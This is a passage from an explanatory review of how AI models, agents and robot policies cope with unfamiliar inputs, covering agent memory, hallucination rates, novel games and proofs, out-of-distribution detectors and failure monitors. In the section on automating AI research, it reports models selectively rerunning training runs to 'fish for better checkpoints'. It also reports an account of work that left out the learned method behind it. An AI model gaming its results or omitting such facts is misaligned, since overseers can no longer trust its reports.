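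On some of LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, where the robot policies alone almost always failed, the system raised success rates by an average of 54.5 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of the memory and the editing tools. Many of the edits make the present situation look more like an earlier one, which is safe only if the unfamiliar detail is irrelevant. For example, erasing a box from the image would be a mistake if the arm could hit the box.

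### Copying a similar case, including its mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents with memories. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored cases and worked through at least 1,200 tasks under one of four rules about what to store. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

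| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent did worse with 2,125 stored cases than with the original 180. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience following. The more a retrieved task resembles the new one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, even if the stored output was wrong. A larger memory contains closer matches, so the agent copies more faithfully. If it stores every run, many of the cases it copies are its own mistakes.

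To test this, they replaced the driving agent's stored paths with correct ones and left the retrieval unchanged. The agent improved immediately. When the agent stored every run, the gap between the two versions widened over successive tasks, because each copied error was stored as another example to copy. These agents carried errors from one task to the next, unlike a robot that drifts off its path and compounds its errors within a single run.

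Storing only good runs prevents much of this, but it requires a reliable check, as does deleting bad cases. When Xiong and colleagues used the correct answers to judge results and deleted cases that had led to poor ones, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, in part because the model misjudged some useful cases.

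Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long outperformed. Experience following also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but today's models may be better at noticing that a stored answer is wrong.

### When the best match is poor

The hospital agent always retrieves the four most similar cases, and the driving agent the single most similar one, however little they resemble the task. Xiong and colleagues' agents followed distant cases less than close ones, whereas a softmax lookup would follow both equally strongly. With the small fixed memory, the driving agent retrieved less similar cases and its outputs resembled them less. The agents' behavior is closer to case-based decision theory, which gives remote cases little weight, and the agents can rely on the language model's general knowledge instead.

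The evidence for this is a trend in running averages as the memories grew, so it does not isolate the effect of distance. Still, the driving agent's results suggest that a distant case with a correct answer does less harm than a close one with a wrong answer.

Some poor matches look like good ones. Xiong and colleagues found stored cases that closely resembled new tasks but whose solutions had little in common with what the agent produced. For example, a search that compares wording would rate "How many patients arrived in March?" and "How many patients who arrived in March had been here before?" as close, but the two questions need different code. When the researchers used correct answers to find and delete cases that had helped little, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%.

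They also sorted the tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group at a time, so the kind of task changed abruptly twice. Performance generally stayed close to its level with the tasks in mixed order. However, each group was unfamiliar only at first, since the agents soon had successful cases from it. The agents also stored new cases only after a comparison with the correct answer, which an agent in a truly new situation would not have.

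Accurate records can also be unhelpful. In *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026) studied simulated robots that had to find their way to a goal. After each round, a language model read reports on the round and revised each robot's movement settings, while a separate controller learned by trial and error. Starting from a robot's previous settings helped on average when the model read only that robot's reports, but did harm when it also read other robots' reports. Later in training, showing the model the old settings for reference worked better than having it edit them.

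The same revision could help a controller with little training and hinder one with more, so the usefulness of a precedent depends partly on the controller that has to carry it out. When Dong and colleagues changed how the robots turned, the robots failed at times while adapting, which the high success rates at the end did not reflect. The experiment had only three runs, which differed in several ways, so its averages are rough.

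### Guessing when there is no stored answer

An agent without a separate memory has only what training left in its weights. Kang and colleagues, whose image networks' outputs drifted towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, reported a similar effect in language models in 2024. A model's replies to unfamiliar questions depended on the examples in its final training whose answers it had not already known. A model taught to give definite answers to those examples did the same with other unfamiliar questions, while one taught to reply "I don't know" tended to reply that way instead.

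Guessing is still common in late 2026. AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions across many topics, and its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it can't give the correct one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers more of the test's questions correctly than Astra, so knowing more facts does not by itself make a model better at declining.

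A high guessing rate may reflect incentives as much as a failure to recognise unfamiliar questions. If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. With the rewards Kang and colleagues used for photographs, 1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, a guess has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In Artificial Analysis's overall index (2026), accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for 5%.

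### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out what to do in turn-based games it has never seen. The games come with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes the release of 135 games in March 2026 and gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The scores have since risen enormously. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a second set-up, the software also keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. There the best score was 99.9%:

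| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Remembering earlier parts of the same game helped the model more than reasoning for longer. An older model depended on memory in the same way. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An agent starts a new game with no precedents but collects some as it plays, so a set-up that discards them makes the later levels harder than necessary.

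ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions each person needed. In the second set-up, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans in a compact code of its own. When researchers let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game and a tool that compared its predictions with what happened.

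Other successful agents also test the rules they infer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which solved all the public games in July 2026 and can build a runnable model of a game for planning. Another agent, Retrodict, can act on a proposed rule only after showing that the rule reproduces everything the agent has recorded. KataGo's search inherited its network's errors about rings, but an agent that compares its model with the actual game can discover errors in the model.

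The games stay new because each has its own rules and requires only very basic knowledge, and because the organisers publish only some of them. Astra's scores come from the semi-private set. A company could still train on the public games or on similar ones it designs, so the hidden games may be more familiar than they seem. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

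### A training method that models could not reinvent

Research tasks are a harder test because the answer may not exist yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training language models, then compared the results with a method people had recently published. The models had not seen that method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and could not use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

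On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Most of what worked seemed to come from methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score highest. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average.

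The models may have failed here for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human one. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human method and abandoned it after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The 15% is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems than it appears, because models that probably had a precedent also fell short.

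### A proof with an unfamiliar construction

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. Some of these puzzles have an assignment that satisfies nearly every rule, while in others no assignment satisfies more than a few. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

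*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing values as long strings so that a random test can check them. Specialists already had the "long code" and the "short code", but the proof uses neither. The same release included a faster way to multiply matrices, which Aaronson describes as completely different from the approach behind the previous record.

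These results are strong evidence that AI can go beyond stored answers, because no complete proof of the conjecture existed for a model to memorise. Parts of the proof could still have had precedents. Moshkovitz noted that the paper draws on a lot of earlier work, often without explaining why it applies. Moshkovitz was writing within a day of the release, when apparently nobody yet understood the proof, so later readers may recognise more of its construction. People were making progress in the field too, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

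### Whether checking and repetition explain the difference

One possible explanation is that a proof can be checked exactly and an agent can try as often as it likes. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and a checker recognises every success. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of being correct (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one is correct is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.995% for 10,000. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 10,000 attempts at random still has only a 0.1% chance of being right.

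Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, even when the proof is far too long for people to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, each attempt took expensive training runs, and luck could make a useless method look good.

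Other research tests fit this explanation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents do well on research tasks with results that are easy to verify. *Evaluations and Measurement* describes a Princeton project in which researchers gave agents the questions behind their own papers, graded the results and rejected them. An agent cannot run a program to check whether such a paper is good, because that takes judgement.

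But a checker only selects from the attempts an agent makes. If the agent never proposes anything like the right construction, p is zero and repetition does not help. The agent therefore needs to produce promising attempts by combining familiar parts or reasoning towards new ones. Repetition can also explain less in ARC-AGI-3, because its agents received credit for using few actions. They did have reliable feedback, since the same action in the same position always has the same result.

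A problem can also be easy to check without requiring much novelty. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI system that made a piece of code used in protein prediction run more than 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Checking and repetition probably explain much of the difference between the proofs and the failed research, but the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks involved different models, budgets and kinds of work. A list of published proofs also does not show how many problems the same system failed to solve.

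A self-driving car that encounters a truck full of traffic lights has only one attempt at responding, and nothing checks its decision. The chance that every attempt succeeds therefore matters more here than the chance that at least one does.

### Small changes to easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both chances on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or visual details but require the same skill. Every model answered each question six times.

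If a model gets c of its six answers right, the estimated chance that four answers to that question would all be right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If five of six answers to a question are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is 5/15, or one third, although the chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%. Multiplying the chances that all four are right across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

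| Model | One try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it tends to get wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

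Failing one question was a poor predictor of how a model would do on the others in the family. Each of the 12 best models erred on only one question in most of the families where it made any errors. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Evidently, a problem that people would see as a close precedent can be of little help to a model, and the models share some of these weak spots.

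Some errors look like experience following, even though the model has no separate memory. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the key condition. The robots that fetched alphabet soup when asked for tomato sauce made a similar mistake.

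Most of the errors, about 73%, came instead from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its all-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused at least one model to fail, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

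### Unknown distance from the training data

The main limit of all these tests is that nobody outside the laboratories can check how closely a model's training data resembled the test. He and colleagues could compare their robot's movement with each of its 30 demonstrations, but outsiders cannot search GPT-6 Astra's training data for a similar game, proof or riddle. They therefore cannot plot how its success varies with a task's distance from the most similar training example.

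Test designers keep some of their material private. ARC Prize holds back games, Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, and Artificial Analysis removed questions from its public set when it updated AA-Omniscience. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising those exact questions, but its training data may still contain very similar ones.

Epoch AI relied on dates instead, choosing a paper published too late for its two models to have learned from it. Newer models, however, could have learned from the paper. The researchers had to infer from Astra's behaviour that it had already learned the method, partly because it searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, "SDPO". Astra's account of its work did not mention the method. Without clues like that search, the researchers could have mistaken a model's use of a method it had learned for its own invention.

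## Detector tests: recognising unfamiliar inputs and predicting failure

Engineers who train a robot policy can usually compare each new camera image with the policy's training images, whereas outsiders cannot compare a new task with GPT-6 Astra's training data. A detector automates the engineers' comparison by giving each input a score. Ideally, it raises an alarm while there is still time to act.

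### Four common scores

A classifier already produces one possible score, which is its confidence in its top answer. Researchers call this the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x) = \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here p(c | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c for input x, and a low score triggers the alarm. This test suits networks that revert to a constant, low-confidence prediction on unfamiliar inputs, but not those whose confidence rises towards 100% on such inputs.

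The Mahalanobis distance uses a network's features e(x), the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together. A departure from the average counts for more if familiar inputs barely vary in that direction. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 100. Being 5 units from the average adds 25 to the score for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

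A third score is the distance to the nearest stored case, which a lookup policy computes anyway:

$$s(x) = \min_i\, \lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert$$

The fourth is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of M networks that differ because their training started from different random weights. Let p_m be the probabilities from network m and p̄ their average. Entropy, H, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and the disagreement is

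$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

If one network assigns a 100% probability to a picture showing a cat and another assigns 100% to it showing a dog, their average prediction is 50–50. That average has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks predict 50–50, the disagreement is 0, because the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit.

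Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Odd features and unsure labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favours a label, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Either score can be normal for an entirely new input.

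A network trained to tell cats, trucks and aeroplanes apart did so with 95% accuracy. It had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so when it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Confidence-based detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, so a classifier that must choose one label will have low confidence even if its training data were full of desks. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of unfamiliar things, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another test, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

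Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by building an "oracle" with information that real detectors lack. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier on their features to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a lower bound for every feature-based method, but the bound is approximate because a more complex classifier might do better.

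The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it included many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful ones raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at recognising other sets, so an engineer would have to know what the new situations will look like before choosing the features.

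### Common remedies

Larger networks with more training data learn more features, which improves detection, but slowly. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was trained on internet-scale data, and the oracle's error on its features was still above 5%.

Ensembles have a different weakness, because their networks agree more about all inputs as familiar data accumulate, even inputs unlike any of that data. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a related method that represents uncertainty about a network's last layer. It got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

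Engineers can also train a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of most kinds of new object but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10%. A car trained this way could detect strange cargo more often but recognise ordinary traffic less reliably in bad weather.

Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. Li and colleagues consider this approach unrealistic for driverless cars, because each new situation differs from the last.

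### Why a likelihood is not enough

A generative model learns the probability density p(x) of the training data, so it seems natural to raise an alarm when p(x) is low. By Bayes' rule, though, the odds that an input is new are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{new})}{p(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

The model gives only p(x). The odds that an input is new also depend on p(x | new), the density of new inputs, which nobody can learn from familiar data.

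Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores larger values as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

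The conflict between modelling the training data accurately and detecting unfamiliar inputs also appeared with images. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Among models trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at recognising pictures of other things as unfamiliar.

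### When detection is possible at all

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) work out when it is possible to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, and nothing in those examples favours the right one. Further assumptions can rule out enough of them:

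| Assumption | Can a method learn to detect unfamiliar inputs? | Is there a limit, known in advance, on the examples needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of at least a known size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
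| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a density for familiar inputs | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if it would be familiar under every set of distributions that fits the examples. When the gap is at least τ, this means accepting anything within τ of a stored example, so the nearest-case score with a threshold of τ is the right detector. But this detector may have to store a very large number of cases. With ten independent features and a gap of a tenth of each feature's range, the earlier count of cells gives about 10 billion.

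Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. There was no such gap for the dogs in Li and colleagues' work, because the network's features did not preserve the difference between dogs and cats, even though the two are easy to tell apart in the photographs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failing runs

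Even a perfect novelty detector would not predict failure, because a policy can succeed on unfamiliar inputs. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or a new layout, and did 200 runs for each kind. The robot failed in 77.5% of the runs with camera changes but only 27.5% of those with layout changes. Stopping the robot for every new layout would have prevented about 2.6 successes for every failure it prevented.

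The alarm in He and colleagues' Action Lookup Table goes off when no stored moment is similar enough to the present one, and the choice of threshold matters a lot. In one version, a threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven tests with distractions. At 0.75 it flagged only two, and the table found the correct demonstration in the other five, so at least five of the seven alarms at 0.9 were unnecessary.

Policies also fail in familiar conditions. A simulated surgical robot failed to pick up a needle in 10 of 20 runs without any deliberate disturbance (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*). A check of the first image would probably not have raised an alarm. A run-time monitor operates throughout the task, so it can also respond to a slipping grip or a movement that has gone off course.

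### Five run-time monitors

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a monitor built only from successful runs. Its most reliable score uses a flow model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic observations. Running the network backwards turns an observation into noise. Ordinary observations land near the centre of the noise distribution, while strange ones tend to land further out.

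FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), examines the policy's actions as well as its observations. For observations, it trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights. The trained network's error is low on familiar observations and higher on new ones. For actions, FIPER samples many possible action chunks and measures their entropy. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its samples may form two tight groups, which have low entropy even if they are far apart. When the policy is uncertain, the samples scatter and entropy is high. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores have been high over a short period.

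Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) designed *VLA-FAIL* to be fast enough for large VLAs, and it adds only 1–2% to the time needed to choose an action. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's features and compares each plan with the one before. If a robot plans ten movements but carries out only five before planning again, the last five of the old plan overlap with the first five of the new one. Repeated disagreement suggests that the robot has no stable plan. Either score can trigger the alarm.

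The surgical monitor uses a flow model to learn which camera views normally follow, given recent images and the robot's next four commands. Its score measures how unusual the actual view is. A frozen camera or a dropped needle breaks the expected sequence even if each image looks ordinary. When Huang and colleagues removed the commands from the model's input, the share of failures the monitor detected fell from 95.6% to 83.4%.

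VLA-Scope is the only one of the five that trains on failures. It first uses the opening image and instruction to classify the kind of change. It then combines that label with the robot's movements and internal features to estimate the risk of failure, and updates the estimate after every action.

In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor caught and the share of successes that it did not flag. VLA-FAIL's result is instead the area under a precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures.

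| Monitor | Signal | Trains on failures? | Accuracy | Time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Unusual observations, for its most reliable score | No | About 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | New observations and scattered actions | No | 78% | After 30% of the maximum run length |
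| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | Unusual features or inconsistent plans | No | Area of 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | After 18% and 47% of a run, counting missed failures as 100% |
| VLA-Scope (Zhu and colleagues) | Kind of change, movements and features | Yes | 79% | Judged after 60 of up to 220 actions |
| Surgical monitor (Huang and colleagues) | Unexpected changes in the camera view | No | 97% with a wrist camera, 73% with a fixed one | 0.98 seconds after the failure begins, with the wrist camera |

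### Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

Some of these figures are best cases. The 76% and 74% for FAIL-Detect come from using the score that worked best in each setting, which an engineer would not know beforehand. Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's threshold type and time window based on results across the same tasks they report.

The teams also tested each other's scores and got lower results, as new monitors tend to do best in their own designers' tests. FAIL-Detect's flow-based score averaged 69% on the FIPER tasks, where FIPER's action score averaged 74%. On the surgical tasks, FIPER's action score raised no false alarms but caught only 29.4% of failures, for an accuracy of about 65%.

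Detection also depends on how failures arise. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of their 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or blurring the image as if blood had splashed on the lens. With the wrist camera, their monitor caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. With the fixed camera, it caught only 20% of the natural failures, probably because that camera had a poorer view of the instrument's tip.

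Training on failures has a similar limitation. VLA-Scope recognised changed inputs with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.818 for a nearest-case score that used only normal examples. But Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same seven kinds of change, using different tasks, so the test does not measure how well it would recognise a kind of change absent from its training.

VLA-Scope's predictions improve as the robot acts. Its AUROC for eventual failure was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, so later warnings are more reliable but leave less time to respond. If any score above 0.5 during the first 60 actions counts as an alarm, the monitor caught 83.5% of failures but also flagged 50.7% of successful runs. Using only the score at the 60th action lowers those figures to 70.7% and 12.5%.

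Some failures give the monitors little to detect. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may look normal. The robots that fetched alphabet soup instead of tomato sauce could be an example. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is doing the right task. But when Huang and colleagues tried a small one on the surgical tasks, it caught only about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms in at least 12.5% of successful runs.

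### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms without any examples of failure. Engineers record N successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is

$$\lambda = s_{(\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil)}$$

where s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest of the N scores and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs and a target of 5%. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

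If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs, itself included. The chance that it has the highest score, and so triggers a false alarm, is at most 1 in 20. With only 18 calibration runs, the threshold would have to be the 19th lowest score, which does not exist. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration runs. Because the threshold is based on the highest score in each run, the 5% limit applies to the whole run, however many times the monitor checks it.

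The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 successful runs that engineers might record. There is a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance that none of the 19 is among the highest-scoring 10% of successful runs. The threshold would then be too low, and more than 10% of later successes would trigger an alarm.

Combining detectors also changes the limit on false alarms. If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, requiring both to raise an alarm keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but accepting an alarm from either can raise it to 10%. FIPER requires both alarms. When Römer and colleagues accepted either alarm instead, with the same thresholds, the monitor caught every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs.

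FIPER's headline accuracy comes from a threshold that has no such guarantee. With that threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures but raised alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a threshold that has the guarantee, it caught 72% and raised alarms in 16%, and its average warning came later, at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%. The 16% is consistent with the guarantee, which does not cover the successful runs in altered conditions that the tests included.

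The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the recorded ones could be reordered without changing their joint probability. A change in conditions breaks this. Xu and colleagues set FAIL-Detect's thresholds in familiar conditions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel of a new colour. Most scores flagged most runs, including many that succeeded. Successful runs were often slower and jerkier than in familiar conditions, so their scores were higher.

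Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better, but a robot in a new situation has no such successes to use. The original thresholds still worked in simulation when the camera moved by 10 cm, so a detector can still work after its guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also never covered missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### When most alarms are false

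The value of an alarm also depends on how common novel cases are. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel cases but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900. Of its 5,090 alarms, 95, or about 1.9%, are for novel cases.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Checking more often makes this harder. A car that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

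Tests that contain many failures can hide how often a monitor's alarms would be false in use. The surgical test had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With the wrist camera, the monitor raised 306 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms were correct. If only 1 run in 100 failed in use, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 28% of its alarms would be correct.

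Whether false alarms matter depends on their consequences. In the earlier example, a policy failed 510 times per million situations, nearly always in the 1,000 novel ones. Adding the detector above would cut failures to about 35, assuming its fallback always works in novel situations, but the system would also stop needlessly about 50,000 times. If more than about 1 in 100 of those needless stops causes a failure, the detector causes more failures than it prevents.

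### What to do after an alarm

The tests of the five monitors evaluated their alarms but not what a robot should do after one. Stopping is the simplest response and is often reasonable for an arm above a table, but it can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or holding tissue during surgery. The simulated cars that stopped in intersections also created a new hazard.

Late detection also limits the benefit. The surgical monitor's average delay of 0.98 seconds might be short enough to limit the damage from a slipping needle, but with the same delay, a car at 100 km/h would travel 27 metres before it began to brake.

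Asking a person takes longer still. Kang and colleagues' image networks could abstain at any moment for a fixed reward of zero, but a machine that asks a person for help may have to wait until someone is free. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, one helper could just keep up with 30 cars if their requests were evenly spaced. If all 30 asked at once, the last would wait 58 minutes. New conditions often affect many machines at once, as when a blackout overloaded the remote helpers for a fleet of driverless cars.

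A system can also switch to a simpler controller, but the replacement has to suit the new conditions. In He and Liu's video-streaming tests, rules for switching that were written without data from the new networks did worse than always using one engineered controller. In a car, the new controller also has to take over mid-manoeuvre, perhaps when the car is already skidding.

The fourth option is to steer the robot back to familiar states. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, trained an encoder E that turns a camera image s into a point in space. If the robot moves by a, and the next image is s′, the point moves by the same amount:

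$$E(s') = E(s) + a$$

A second network estimates ρ, the density of demonstrated positions, given the object's starting position. The recovery movement, η∇ρ, points towards where demonstrations were more common and is scaled by η. The robot combines this movement with the ordinary policy's choice, using weights that depend on the estimated density.

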